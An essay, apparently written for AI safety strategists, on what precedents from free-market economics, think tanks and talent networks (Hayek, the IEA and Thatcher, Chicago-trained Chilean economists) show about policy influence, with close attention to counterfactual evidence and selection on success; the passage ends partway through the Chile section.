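# Idea movements, talent networks and think tanks in other fields as precedents for AI safety strategy

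## What are the channels of policy influence, and how can one tell which of them mattered?

AI safety is the research, policy work and advocacy that aim to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. The field is young, and only governments can provide much of what its members want, such as binding rules for companies or agreements between rival states. Its strategists and funders therefore study older movements that set out to change policy, such as those of free-market economists, conservative lawyers, nuclear strategists, arms-control scientists and environmentalists. Kerry Vaughan wrote a history of free-market economics for effective altruists, whose movement looks for the most effective ways to do good and supplied many of AI safety's early backers. In GiveWell's *A Conversation with Steve Teles on June 12, 2013* (2013), Holden Karnofsky, later a leading figure at the AI safety funder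 Open Philanthropy, interviewed Teles, a historian of the conservative legal movement. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) examines past protests against nuclear weapons, genetically modified crops and other technologies to see whether a campaign to slow AI has any precedent. It is hard to tell from such histories what caused a policy to change, because a movement can be present, loud and well funded at the time and still have had little to do with it.

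### Four channels

The histories of these movements feature four channels of influence, or routes by which a movement affects policy: ideas, people, institutions and mass mobilization. Free-market economists used ideas, arguing against state planning in books and journals for decades before governments took up their case. Movements supply people through talent networks, which are organized groups that find, train and connect people who later hold posts with power over policy. The famous example is the economists who studied at the University of Chicago and then ran Chile's economic ministries. Institutions are organizations that keep working whoever is in office. They include think tanks, which produce research and proposals from outside government to try to influence it; the RAND Corporation has supplied analysis to the American military since the 1940s. Mass mobilization is pressure on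 politicians from large numbers of people, through protest, membership, voting or campaign spending that draws on public feeling. Millions of Americans turned out for the first Earth Day in 1970, the year Congress passed the Clean Air Act.

These channels depend on one another, because a policy change needs both a worked-out proposal and a sympathetic official to adopt it. *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Teles and Schmitt, 2011) describes an American case in which one channel was missing. Reformers spent decades persuading the medical profession that research comparing treatments should guide care, but they had no grassroots campaign to match, and opponents managed to pass the idea off as "death panels". Harrison thinks that two channels mattered in Kazakhstan, which inherited Soviet nuclear weapons in 1991. A network of American and Soviet arms-control experts persuaded two US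 senators to create a programme that paid for disarmament, and a domestic protest movement had already helped to shut the country's main test site.

Shares of credit for a policy therefore need not add up to one hundred percent. If the policy needed both the experts and the crowds, removing either would have stopped it, so each can truthfully claim credit for the whole result.

### How policy windows open

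Governments can attend to only a few problems at a time, and they fail to adopt many of the policies that reach their agenda. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) sets out to explain why. The best-known answer comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people in American health and transport policy and published *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* in 1984. He described three streams, which *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2013) presents as a way to explain the gap between noticing a problem and adopting a solution.

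In the problem stream, conditions such as rising prices or dirty rivers compete for attention until an accident or a bad statistic convinces officials that they must respond to one. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, often for years and often before anyone in power has asked for them. In the politics stream, elections, turnover among officials and shifts in the public mood determine whether those in office are willing to act. The three streams run largely independently.

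An event in the problem or politics stream occasionally opens a policy window, a period in which a previously blocked policy can pass. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis stress that these windows are often brief. Someone then has to join the streams. Kingdon called this person, who may work inside or outside government, a policy entrepreneur. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney 2017) sums up the work as framing the problem, having a solution ready, and using the moment when policymakers have both the motive and the opportunity to adopt it. If no usable proposal exists by then, the window closes and attention moves on.

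The solution may well come before the problem. People with a favourite proposal look for a problem to attach it to. Milton Friedman, whom Vaughan quotes, thought a thinker's main job was to keep alternatives available until events forced a change.

American health reform fits Kingdon's model neatly. Millions of people had no insurance. Advocacy groups and think tanks had settled the outlines of a plan and given it to the presidential candidates before the 2008 election, which then produced a president and a Congress willing to act. But the neat fit is also a reason for caution. Cairney complains that most scholars apply the model superficially, which is easy to do because one can explain any success or failure afterwards by claiming that a window was open or closed. The model is a useful list of what has to be in place for a policy to pass, but it doesn't show who put those things in place.

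### Tests of influence

That question is about a counterfactual: what would have happened had the movement, person or organization not acted. Harrison writes it as a subtraction,

influence = P(outcome, given the protests) − P(outcome, without the protests),

and puts the figure at 40 to 70 percentage points for specific British emissions cuts in 2019 but only 1 to 15 points for Sweden's decision to give up its nuclear weapons programme. The formula is the right one. The numbers are one person's guesses after a few hours of reading on each case, by someone who had joined AI protests, and Harrison says as much. Nobody observes the second probability, so everything depends on how one estimates it. Five kinds of evidence help.

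Timing is the easiest test of whether a channel mattered. Two planned experiments in geo-engineering (cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper air) both ended after public opposition. Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council published an open letter about SCoPEx, a Harvard project, about a month before its advisory committee put the test on hold. The organizers of SPICE, a British project, postponed their experiment on 26 September 2011, and the campaigners' open letter appeared later that day, so it cannot have caused the postponement. Timing does not settle whether opposition mattered to SPICE, however, because the organizers acted partly on opposition they expected, and the lead scientist later blamed a conflict of interest over a patent.

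Comparison cases provide stronger evidence. The ideal one resembles the original in everything except the channel. If a similar country without the think tank adopted the same policy in the same decade, the think tank was probably not needed. Cases where the channel was present but the policy failed are also useful. Teles and Schmitt compare health reform with the effort in the same years to pass a cap-and-trade law for greenhouse gases. Climate campaigners had a long media effort led by a former vice president, a broad coalition behind a single proposal and substantial business support, but their bill never reached the floor of the Senate. So a campaign of that kind was not enough by itself. Two cases are too few to show what made the difference, though, and Teles and Schmitt allow that it may have been luck.

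Documents can show that decision-makers used a movement's material. According to the political scientist Matt Grossmann's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014), the best evidence historians find is a lobbyist's draft of a key provision in the final law, or a policymaker's recollection that one group's endorsement was decisive. A citation in a speech is much weaker evidence, since politicians also collect arguments for what they have already decided to do. The movement's own account is weaker still. Vaughan warns that nearly all successful movements rewrite their history.

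A researcher also has to name rival explanations and, if possible, measure them. Many studies found that American policy follows public opinion. Gilens and Page pointed out that the wishes of the wealthy and of organized groups might correlate with public opinion and be what actually shaped policy. When they analyzed all of these together, as The Journalist's Resource reports, economic elites and business groups had substantial independent influence and average citizens had little or none, so the earlier correlation, though real, had misled people about the cause.

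The strongest designs compare the same people before and after exposure to a movement's ideas, as one study did with the rulings of federal judges who attended Henry Manne's economics courses. A constant leaning towards business would affect a judge's rulings both before and after the course, so it can't explain a change between them. Comparison with judges who had not yet attended accounts for general shifts in opinion over the same years. Such data are rare, because most of the history of ideas and institutions has no dated moment of exposure and no long series of decisions by the same person.

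### Selection on success

All five tests can still mislead if researchers apply them only to movements that won and leave out those that did the same things and lost. This error is called selection on success. Suppose a hundred movements tried to change a law and ten succeeded. A researcher studies the ten, finds that eight ran a talent network, and advises everyone to build one. The researcher would find the same thing in either of the two invented worlds below.

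| | Movements | Won | Share that won |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A, with a talent network | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| World A, without one | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| World B, with a talent network | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| World B, without one | 80 | 2 | 2.5% |

In world A talent networks are common and make no difference. In world B a movement with a network is sixteen times as likely to win. The winners are identical in both; the difference lies entirely in the ninety losers, whom nobody studied. (World B would not prove that networks cause victory either. Perhaps donors only pay for them when the prospects already look good.)

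### What larger samples show

Two bodies of research in American politics avoid selecting only famous successes, one more completely than the other. For *Artists of the Possible* (2014), Grossmann collected 268 books and articles on the history of 14 areas of domestic policy. These sources yielded 790 significant federal policy changes between 1945 and 2004. Coders answered 61 questions about each historian's explanation of each change, recording whom and what the historian credited.

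*Interest group influence on US policy change* (Grossmann 2012) reports that historians credited interest groups in 385 of the 790 policy changes, including 55 percent of the new laws but only 37 percent of the court decisions. Grossmann ranked the executive branch, especially presidents, first among the causes. Lobbying and advocacy by interest groups, deals in Congress and the momentum of earlier policy were also common. Research findings appeared more often than public opinion, but the influential research was mostly summaries by government agencies and interest groups.

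Credit was also very unequal. *What it takes to be a major player in policymaking* (Grossmann, 2014) reports that of nearly 300 groups that historians linked to at least one change, fewer than 10 percent had a part in three or more. An organization's age and the size of its in-house political staff predicted prominence better than its campaign contributions did. This favours lasting institutions, but more of them would not necessarily help, since reported influence peaked under Kennedy and fell in the 1970s, when the number of advocacy groups grew rapidly.

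The main weakness, which Grossmann acknowledges, is that the sample starts from policies that passed, so it omits failed campaigns and groups that succeed by blocking change. This is a large gap, because in Gilens and Page's data, interest groups got their way 74 percent of the time when they opposed a change and only a little over half the time when they wanted one. Historians may also share blind spots. Baumgartner (2017), in *Questions for week 13*, seminar notes on the book, observes that one cannot publish a history whose message is that events made little sense, so the author has to find a pattern. Luck will therefore get less credit than it deserves. The sample also excludes defence and foreign policy, so it has no direct bearing on nuclear strategy or arms control.

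In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) avoided leaving out failures by sampling issues before anyone knew how they would end. They drew organizations from lobbying disclosure reports, giving more active organizations a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue that had come across their desk. This gave 98 issues, from trade with China to the rates that Medicaid pays clinical social workers in nursing facilities. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, identified 214 "sides" (sets of people who wanted the same outcome), and followed each issue for about four years.

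After two years, policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues, and after four years it had still not changed on 58. When policy did change, the change was usually significant (27 issues) rather than modest (13). On 62 of the issues, lobbying began before the study period and continued after it, so a long campaign is normal in advocacy and is not evidence that success is near.

Money was a surprisingly weak predictor of success. No measure of an organization's resources had a correlation with success as high as 0.10, and the side that spent more on lobbying won 52 percent of the time. A larger membership did not help either. One reason is that rich groups often share a side with poor ones. Another is that a strong push for change brings out strong opponents. One side had a large advantage on only 19 issues. Defenders of existing policy had that advantage on seven of them and preserved the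 policy on six. Challengers had it on the other twelve and got some change on five.

The White House mattered far more. In the team's statistical model, existing policy had an 88 percent chance of surviving two years when the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29 percent chance when it was. About 40 percent of the advocates the researchers identified were government officials. Both findings are consistent with influence through people placed in government, though presidents may choose fights they expect to win.

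Money and ideas may still influence policy in ways this study could not detect. Baumgartner and colleagues point out that existing policy already reflects earlier lobbying, so the wealthy may have won before the study began. The sample excludes issues that no lobbyist works on, and a Cato Institute review highlights a remark in the study that the concerns of the poor are absent from the agenda. The sample also undercounts lawsuits and small regulatory matters. The most important limitation for research on intellectual movements is that the study covers only four years. An economist who spends three decades changing what students learn would hardly show up in such data, even if the effort worked.

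### Why advocacy resists measurement

Funders have a harder task than historians because they must judge a campaign while it is still running. Teles and Schmitt argue that the usual evaluation tools, which suit job training or health clinics, are almost useless for this. A cause can make no progress for decades and then advance within months. Interim goals mislead, since a small early law may satisfy politicians or provoke the opposition. A tactic that worked in 1975 may also fail today because opponents learned from its success. Floods of phone calls, for example, impressed Congress only until everyone organized them.

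"The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy," by Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, advises funders to spread their money over many organizations, accept a good deal of waste, and judge the whole portfolio over the longest feasible period. It also recommends assessing advocates instead of single campaigns, by asking whether an organization can read a changing situation and whether its peers take it seriously. It compares the evaluator to an intelligence analyst, who weighs unreliable informants against one another and relies more on experience than on any formula.

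Other evaluators disagreed. A later article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review holds that advocacy can be evaluated rigorously, and David Devlin-Foltz of the Aspen Institute replied that evaluators can rarely establish exactly who caused a change but can still help funders learn. The two sides therefore largely agree about attribution. The weaker part of Teles and Schmitt's case is their confidence in trained judgment, which outsiders can't easily check. They say that politics has vindicated the conservative foundations whose staff relied on it, but this again draws a lesson from successful cases.

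## Did winning over intellectuals bring free-market policy to power?

In *The Intellectuals and Socialism* (1949), Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian economist at the London School of Economics, argued that governments eventually adopt the views of their country's intellectuals, so supporters of free markets should concentrate on winning intellectuals over. Historians usually have to work out a movement's strategy after it has won, but Hayek published this one thirty years beforehand. Margaret Thatcher became British prime minister in 1979, and her governments sold state-owned companies, curbed the trade unions and put fighting inflation ahead of full employment. If Hayek's plan caused these changes, they are strong evidence that ideas can change policy.

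Hayek called himself a liberal in the older sense, meaning someone who wants free trade, private property and limited government. Historians usually call the twentieth-century revival of those ideas neoliberalism.

### Hayek's argument

Hayek's evidence was the history of socialism. He argued that theorists, not workers, invented it, and that intellectuals then spent many years persuading the working class to adopt it. He thought socialist ideals governed the thinking of active intellectuals by the end of the nineteenth century in Germany and by about the First World War in England and France, and that political success followed in each country. In his view, apparent contests between economic interests were often the late result of arguments that a few people had settled long before.

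Hayek used "intellectuals" to mean the people who pass ideas on, such as journalists, teachers, clergymen, radio commentators, novelists and cartoonists, rather than original thinkers or scholars. He called them "secondhand dealers in ideas". They need no special knowledge and, he added, need not even be particularly intelligent, but they must talk and write easily on many subjects and hear of new ideas before their audience does. Scientists and doctors also count as intellectuals whenever they speak outside their own field, because the public still respects them there. A scholar who takes charge of a university or a foundation counts too.

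Intellectuals have power because almost everyone depends on them. A chemist knows chemistry at first hand but learns about tariffs from the newspaper, like anybody else. Intellectuals therefore decide which facts and opinions reach the public, and which experts become famous. For example, Hayek wrote that most of his fellow economists had probably always opposed socialism, but intellectuals took up the views of a minority that other economists thought little of. Employers could do little about this, because editors and lecturers know things their employers don't and have to be given some discretion, which honest people use in line with their convictions. Newspapers with capitalist owners could thus move their readers towards socialism.

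Hayek thought that intellectuals must have opinions on too many questions to study each one, so they judge a proposal by whether it fits the rest of their picture of the world. He thought this gives general, abstract and even vague ideas the most influence. For example, engineers had achieved so much by planning that it seemed obvious that society would gain from a plan too. A businessman could correctly predict that a particular scheme would fail and still lose the argument, because the general belief in planning survived. Winning the argument required refuting that belief, which Hayek admitted nobody had yet done properly.

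He also had an explanation for why so many of the ablest intellectuals were socialists. He thought a career in ideas was the most promising route to influence for clever people who were discontented with society, while those who were content with it had plenty of other routes.

Hayek thought liberals had won their main demands and moved on to details, which bored intellectuals. Those who advised ministers and businessmen were afraid to speculate, because they would lose their influence if they seemed impractical. Only socialists described an entire future society, so people who assumed that the truth lies in the middle kept drifting towards socialism. Hayek therefore wanted a "liberal Utopia" to compete with it, radical enough to excite young people even if it offended the powerful, among whom he included the trade unions. He did not want to limit it to what was politically possible at the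 time, and would leave the compromises to politicians.

Hayek asserted several steps of his argument without evidence. He wrote that once the more active intellectuals have converted to a set of beliefs, its general acceptance is "almost automatic and irresistible", but he did not trace the spread of a single belief from intellectuals to voters. He gave no measure of what intellectuals in Germany, England or France believed at the dates he named. He mentioned no doctrine that intellectuals embraced and the public then refused, so his examples are selected for success. He also did not rule out common causes such as factory work and mass voting, which might have pushed intellectuals and governments in the same direction.

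One of Hayek's own examples, the United States, is evidence against his theory. He thought that American intellectuals after the Second World War seemed as attracted to a planned economy as German and English ones had ever been, and that it was only a matter of time before policy followed. The United States never adopted a planned economy. A follower of Hayek could reply that the liberal revival arrived in time to prevent it, but that would mean the process could be stopped.

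The theory also stops short of government. It explains how an opinion becomes common and leaves out how a common opinion becomes a law.

### From a Swiss hotel to Downing Street

Hayek had started organizing before he published the essay. In 1947 he gathered sympathetic thinkers at Mont Pèlerin in Switzerland, partly funded by an American foundation, the Volker Fund. Butler (2020), in *Removing Obstacles on the Road to Economic Freedom*, counts thirty-nine participants from ten countries, including the economists Milton Friedman and George Stigler and the philosopher Karl Popper. There they founded the Mont Pelerin Society, a closed discussion group. Its statement of aims declared it politically unaligned. It took no positions on policy, and its members would have struggled to agree on any. When some of them defended progressive income tax, Ludwig von Mises, another Austrian economist, called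 the others "a bunch of socialists". Butler, who is the society's secretary, credits it with spreading liberal ideas across the globe, but a group this private could do that only through other organizations.

Antony Fisher, a British businessman, founded the most important of them in Britain. He had read a shortened version of *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek's warning against economic planning, in *Reader's Digest*. *Waging the War of Ideas* (Moore, 2025) describes how he visited Hayek in 1947, planning to enter parliament to spread its message. Hayek advised him to start a research organization instead, to supply material to journalists, academics and other intellectuals, because politicians would follow once those groups had been persuaded. This account comes from Fisher, who published it in 1974, 27 years after the conversation.

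On a trip to the United States in 1952, Fisher saw a free-market think tank he could copy and a method of mass poultry farming. He used the money he made from poultry to found the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA) in London in 1955. Petley (2021), in *'Well grubbed, old mole!'*, quotes a 1956 letter in which Fisher's partner Oliver Smedley insisted that the institute's literature should give no hint of political bias. Smedley feared that if the IEA openly said it was re-teaching free-market economics, enemies might question whether its motives were charitable.

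Events came closest to Hayek's theory in the press. Maurice Green, who edited the *Daily Telegraph* from 1964 to 1974, belonged to the Mont Pelerin Society, and Arthur Seldon of the IEA wrote more than sixty articles for the paper in the 1960s. Peter Jay, economics editor of *The Times*, went to Washington in 1969 and came across Friedman's monetarism, the view that governments should control inflation by limiting the growth of the money supply. The paper's editor, William Rees-Mogg, adopted monetarism in 1973.

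Jay supported the Labour Party. In 1976 he wrote the key passages of a speech in which the Labour prime minister, James Callaghan, told his party's conference that a government could no longer spend its way out of a recession. Callaghan was publicly abandoning Keynesianism, the post-war approach of using public spending and tax cuts to keep people in work. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for Hayek's mechanism, because a journalist picked up an American economist's theory and wrote it into the speech of a prime minister from the party of the trade unions.

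It is harder to say whether the newspapers changed many other minds. Petley thinks it would be wrong to claim that they had a direct effect on opinion, and equally wrong to deny that they had any influence. Newspaper owners and managers also had their own reason to welcome attacks on organized labour, since the print unions held considerable power over their business.

Thatcher, her fellow Conservative politician Keith Joseph and Joseph's adviser Alfred Sherman founded the Centre for Policy Studies in 1974. It departed from Hayek's plan by involving politicians from the start instead of waiting for them to follow public opinion. Fisher meanwhile helped to start think tanks abroad, and in 1981 he founded what is now the Atlas Network to do this systematically.

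On 18 May 1979, two weeks after taking office, Thatcher wrote to Ralph Harris, the director of the IEA, that its groundwork had enabled the Conservatives to rebuild the philosophy on which they had succeeded before. She added, "The debt we owe you is immense," which Moore quotes as a sign of the institute's importance. The letter shows that she knew and valued the IEA's work. But politicians write generous letters to supporters after an election, and this one mentions a philosophy and no particular policy. She had also barely begun to govern, so the letter is little evidence of what later influenced her governments.

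### The case against the intellectuals

Many historians of modern Britain doubt that winning over intellectuals did so much to bring free-market policy to power. The Oxford historian Ben Jackson sets out their objections and then answers them in *Intellectual Histories of Neoliberalism and their Limits* (2026).

Richard Vinen, a historian of Thatcher's Britain, argues that scholars have paid too much attention to think tanks and too little to the ministers and civil servants who took the decisions. Maurice Cowling, a conservative historian who belonged to the intellectual circle, had already raised this possibility in 1989. He estimated that the British "New Right" had consisted of about fifty people and wondered whether they had mattered. Edward Heath, Thatcher's predecessor as Conservative leader, had promised similar changes in 1966 and failed to deliver them in office. Thatcher, Joseph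 and Geoffrey Howe, later her first chancellor, had all gone along with him. Cowling thought the archives might show that the opinions of officials and a few senior politicians had made the difference.

Joseph's change of mind is the best documented among those politicians. He seems to have turned against the post-war settlement first, in the company of advisers and journalists who knew the free-market literature, and then read the theory behind his new position. He took IEA pamphlets on holiday, and in August 1974 he wrote to Harris at the IEA that he was steeping himself in Hayek and was ashamed not to have read *The Constitution of Liberty*, one of Hayek's main books, long before. But *The Times* had printed his first big speech against "30 years of Socialistic fashions" in June, so that book cannot have prompted it. Free-market ideas still influenced him, but a good deal of that influence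 came from a handful of people who dealt with him in person.

Aled Davies, another sceptic, emphasizes changes in finance rather than the role of politicians. Pension funds and other large investors grew in the 1960s and 1970s, Britain loosened its controls on banks, and unregulated international capital markets developed in London. Regardless of what people had read, these changes undermined important parts of the post-war economic model and made a turn to the market easier.

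Jim Tomlinson attributes much of the upheaval that people blame on Thatcher to the decline of industrial employment, which he regards as largely independent of particular governments. David Edgerton describes a shift from a national, industrial economy to an international one based on services. Once Britain could supply its own food and energy, it depended much less on exporting manufactures to pay for imports. Social historians such as Florence Sutcliffe-Braithwaite and Jon Lawrence add that ordinary people had become less deferential and more attached to individual choice before Thatcher came to power, so her governments may have benefited from popular individualism more than they created it.

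Much of the disagreement arises because the historians are trying to explain different things. Tomlinson explains why factories closed and communities suffered, but not why a government chose to sell council houses at a discount. All the rich industrial countries lost factory jobs in these decades, as Jackson points out, so deindustrialization alone cannot explain whatever was distinctive about British policy. Davies's argument challenges Hayek's more, because changes in finance narrowed the choices open to any government. Vinen's challenges it most directly, because it concerns the same decisions that the intellectuals' admirers credit to them.

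### Four ways in which ideas can matter

Jackson accepts much of this. His chapter first appeared in *The Neoliberal Age?* (2021), which he edited with Davies and Sutcliffe-Braithwaite and which includes a chapter by Edgerton, so he was arguing with close colleagues. He thinks the sceptics attack a cruder claim than historians of ideas need to make, and he distinguishes four ways ideas can matter.

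Ideas can serve as a record of social change whether or not they influenced anyone. In 1966 Seldon wrote that people whom shops and airlines treated "like lords and ladies" would not much longer put up with being humble supplicants at the state school or the doctor's surgery. The passage shows that some people already saw rising consumer spending as a threat to public services.

Specialists also supply concepts that governments cannot invent themselves. Many policymakers in the 1960s believed they could lower unemployment by accepting somewhat higher inflation. Friedman's presidential address to the American Economic Association in 1967 popularized the case against this. He argued that extra spending may create jobs at first, but workers come to expect rising prices and demand wages that keep pace. The gain in employment then disappears, while the inflation stays. On this view, a government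 should follow a rule for the money supply and aim for stable prices.

The political scientist Jim Bulpitt noted that the Conservatives had a political motive for liking this theory. Governments usually restrained inflation by negotiating wage limits with the unions, and many people thought that such bargaining lost the party votes. A government could set a target for the money supply without the unions' consent. Jackson replies that this motive was not enough, because officials, investors and economic commentators had to find the policy credible. They would not have accepted a doctrine that the party had made up, so it had to come from qualified economists.

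That is a good argument that academic economics mattered, but a weaker one that think tanks did, because the British Treasury would surely have heard of a lecture by the president of the American Economic Association without the IEA's help. Monetarism also proved very hard to carry out and caused the Thatcher government enormous trouble.

People also need ideas to interpret events. Britain had high inflation in 1974, and Joseph's speeches, which cited IEA pamphlets, argued that this showed the state had been doing too much for thirty years. Enoch Powell, a Conservative politician and Mont Pelerin member, had drawn on the same body of theory to make a similar case in the late 1960s, with much less success. Jackson gives two reasons for this. Powell spoke as an outsider, without the authority of a leading figure in a party that hoped to govern, and the economy did not yet look bad enough for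 listeners to believe that the whole system was failing.

Finally, an idea can shape a specific policy. Sceptics usually mean this kind of influence, and it is the hardest to document. Four cases come closest to showing it.

Matthew Francis studied how the Thatcher government sold state assets. The government gave priority to small investors and employees, and sold council houses to their tenants at large discounts. The Treasury often objected that other methods would raise more money, but ministers went ahead, so they must have valued wide ownership for reasons other than revenue. Those reasons may have been partly ideological, because Conservatives had been discussing property and democracy in neoliberal terms since the 1970s. Ministers may also have hoped that new owners would vote for them.

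Competitive tendering for council services is a better-documented case. In 1980 the Adam Smith Institute, another free-market think tank, published a pamphlet by Michael Forsyth, a London councillor. Forsyth drew on the work of Gordon Tullock, an American economist and Mont Pelerin member, and proposed that private firms should compete to provide council services, which would avoid the row that outright privatization would cause. Thatcher's policy unit ordered 20,000 copies for Conservative councils, and her governments gradually required councils to put more services out to tender.

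The nursery vouchers that John Major's government introduced in 1995 also followed pamphlets from free-market think tanks. David Soskin wrote one of them and then went to work in Major's policy unit. But Soskin ran a chain of private nurseries, so the vouchers could be explained by the influence of ideas, by the placing of people in government or by business lobbying.

On pensions, the think tanks got only part of what they wanted. People close to the Centre for Policy Studies argued that each worker should own and manage an individual pension fund. Some in the government opposed the plan, and it had serious practical problems, so ministers settled for letting people choose between pension providers.

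These cases show that free-market think tanks influenced the design of some policies, but not that the whole change of direction depended on them. Jackson argues that well-funded organizations skilfully marketed free-market ideas as part of a political strategy, which is very different from Hayek's view that ideas spread through an irresistible process. He also acknowledges that feminism, nationalism and other ideologies changed Britain in these years, often in ways that neoliberals disliked.

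He also notes that opinion research found much of the electorate never accepted some central neoliberal beliefs. This fits poorly with Hayek's view that intellectuals would change policy by first changing what the public thought.

### Do think tanks make countries more free-market?

A single country's history cannot show what would have happened without the think tanks. *The Global Spread of Think Tanks and Economic Freedom* (Powell and Ryan, 2017) compares many countries. Only a few had a free-market think tank before 1980, but by the time of the study nearly 500 operated in nearly 100 countries. The study measures each country's exposure in "think tank years", so three think tanks that have each existed for ten years count as thirty. It then examines how the country's economic freedom score changed over five- and ten-year periods.

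Such scores measure how far a government leaves the economy to markets. A country does well on the Fraser Institute's index, one of the two main ones, if it has low taxes and spending, secure property rights, stable money, free trade and light regulation, according to the Bush Center's *Capitalism is (Slowly) Winning Around the World*. Powell and Ryan found that countries with more think tank years had larger increases in their scores.

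This is a correlation, and other things could easily produce it. Donors have more reason to fund a think tank where the government is already sympathetic. It is just as likely that a third factor caused both. The collapse of communism in Eastern Europe made it possible to open a free-market think tank in Warsaw, and it also brought in governments that began to free prices and sell state companies. Think tanks and scores would have risen together there even if the think tanks had no influence on policy. Starting scores matter too. *The Determinants of Economic Freedom*, a survey by Lawson, Murphy and Powell (2018), reports that countries with high scores find it harder to improve further. It lists past scores, democracy and inequality among the most consistent correlates of economic freedom, and its summary of the main findings does not mention think tanks.

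The researchers were not neutral about the result. One of them, Benjamin Powell, directs the Free Market Institute at Texas Tech University, which now houses the Mont Pelerin Society's headquarters. He became a director of the society the year after the study appeared and later its treasurer. Texas Tech also lists him as an editorial board member, since 2009, of the journal that published the study. The outcome measure has similar origins. The Patriot Post's *Think Tanks Measure Global Economic Freedom* (2013) notes that think tanks produce both of the main indices. These ties don't make the finding wrong, but they are a good reason to want a replication by people who would have been happy with the opposite answer.

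Ryan had worked on a more careful study of American states, and it found much less. Leeson, Ryan and Williamson (2012), in *Think tanks*, collected the tax filings of 51 free-market think tanks in 45 states and calculated what they spent per thousand residents each year from 1997 to 2009. They compared this with eight policies that the think tanks wanted to change, including tax rates, public spending and the number of public employees. In outline, their model was

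policy in a state this year = a + b × (think tank spending there j years ago) + state effect + year effect + error,

with j running from one to four. The state and year effects do the same work as the comparisons in the study of judges who took Manne's courses, removing permanent differences between states and changes that hit every state at once. The remaining coefficient, b, shows whether policy moved after a state's think tanks spent more than usual.

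Mostly it did not. For sales tax the results even changed direction: more spending went with lower rates one year later and with higher rates two years later. Spending by lobby groups, on the other hand, did correlate with current policy. The one encouraging result for think tanks was that residents held more pro-market attitudes in states where think tanks spent more. (The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, posted a summary of *Think Tanks* that reports a pro-market effect on several policies. The published paper says otherwise, so the summary may describe an earlier draft.)

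Leeson and colleagues suggest that think tanks may work by changing public attitudes over decades, which thirteen years of data could not show. Hayek believed something similar, and it may be true. But almost any disappointing result could be explained this way, and the explanation fits poorly with the cross-country study, which found the association within five or ten years. Leeson and colleagues acknowledge that even their positive findings cannot establish cause. Donors and founders may prefer states where people already like markets, and the researchers could find no good statistical way to separate this from the think tanks' own effect.

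Later history is also a reason not to read too much into such averages. The Hoover Institution reports that economic freedom worldwide peaked in 2019 and then fell, which the index links to governments' response to the coronavirus pandemic. Scores fell even as established think tanks grew older.

### Crisis and the ideas "lying around"

Britain's own emergency in the 1970s is the simplest rival explanation for Thatcherism. Oil prices jumped after the Yom Kippur War of 1973, and inflation and unemployment rose together. Keynesian policy was to spend more when unemployment was high and less when inflation was high, but governments could not do both at once. Years of exhausting wage negotiations had also made the unions unpopular. Voters were likely to turn against whichever party was in power and whatever economic theory it had been using. Petley adds that monetarism gave the Conservatives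 a new justification for cutting public spending and weakening the unions, which many of them had wanted to do anyway.

The dates support this explanation. When oil prices rose, the IEA had been publishing for eighteen years with little effect on government policy. Then Rees-Mogg converted in 1973, Joseph broke with his party's record in 1974 and Callaghan gave his speech in 1976. If steady persuasion had caused these conversions, we would expect them to be more spread out, although persuasion can also build up before its effects are visible.

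A crisis can lead to different policies, though. The left of the Labour Party had its own programme of import controls and more state planning. French voters, who had lived through the same oil shocks, elected a Socialist president in 1981, and his government nationalized banks and large industrial firms before changing course.

Friedman's advice to keep alternatives available until events force a change combines the two explanations. He gave it in his 1982 preface to a new edition of *Capitalism and Freedom*, arguing that what people do in a crisis depends on the ideas that are "lying around". In 1951 he had sounded more like Hayek, predicting that a new current of opinion would guide the next generation of legislators. By 1982 he had watched opinion shift for decades and seen how much the shift depended on events.

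His version explains the British record better than Hayek's does. It accounts for Enoch Powell, who had the ideas but no crisis, and for why proposals that the IEA had been making for years suddenly found readers. In The Patriot Post (2013), the head of Atlas quoted the historian Daniel Stedman Jones's judgment that "luck, opportunism, and a set of contingent circumstances" had mattered most, and largely agreed, adding that the network was ready when the moment came. This supports the same view, and it is credible because people who run think tanks have little reason to play down what think tanks achieve.

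Heath's government is the difficult case for Friedman. Unemployment rose sharply while Heath was prime minister, and in 1972 he responded with more public spending and more intervention in industry. Free-market proposals were already available, and the IEA had existed for seventeen years. By 1979 Britain had been through far worse inflation, and the Conservative Party had a leader and several senior figures who had spent five years working out what they would do differently. Hayek expected such politicians to appear once intellectuals had converted the public, but in Britain a small group of politicians sought out the ideas themselves, and much of the public was never converted.

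## Did training foreign economists give Chicago control of policy in Chile?

Hayek's plan was slow because it depended on persuading journalists, teachers and voters before it could reach a government. Chile's free-market economists skipped most of those steps. The University of Chicago began training young Chileans in economics in 1956, and within twenty years several of them were ministers under General Augusto Pinochet, the dictator who ruled Chile from 1973 to 1990. Chileans called them the Chicago Boys. A few dozen scholarships were not enough to give them control of economic policy, since the same people had failed to get much the same programme adopted three years before the coup that brought Pinochet to power.

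### A contract for four professors

Most Latin American economists of the 1950s favoured tariffs and state planning, and the United Nations commission that promoted these policies was based in Santiago. Albion Patterson, who worked for the US foreign aid agency, wanted Chileans to learn a different kind of economics. The University of Chile turned the idea down. Its economists leaned left and thought Chicago's free-market views too extreme, according to *Los "Chicago Boys"* (Reinhardt, 2012), an undergraduate thesis based on archives and interviews. The Catholic University of Chile, which ProMarket calls the bastion of the country's conservative elite, wanted a better economics department and accepted.

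The University of Chicago and the Catholic University of Chile signed a three-year agreement in 1956 and renewed it twice, as Pinera (2003) recalls in *How Chile Was Saved*. American aid money paid for it, with support from the Ford Foundation. Sergio de Castro, one of the early students and later finance minister, wrote that the stated goal was to give the Catholic University at least four full-time professors with rigorous training. ProMarket counts 26 Chileans who studied at Chicago between 1956 and 1964. Almost a hundred went in total, according to Montes in *Friedman's two visits to Chile in context*, but only six had earned a doctorate there by 1973. Their mentor was Arnold Harberger, a Chicago economist with a Chilean wife, rather than Milton Friedman, who supervised only one of the six.

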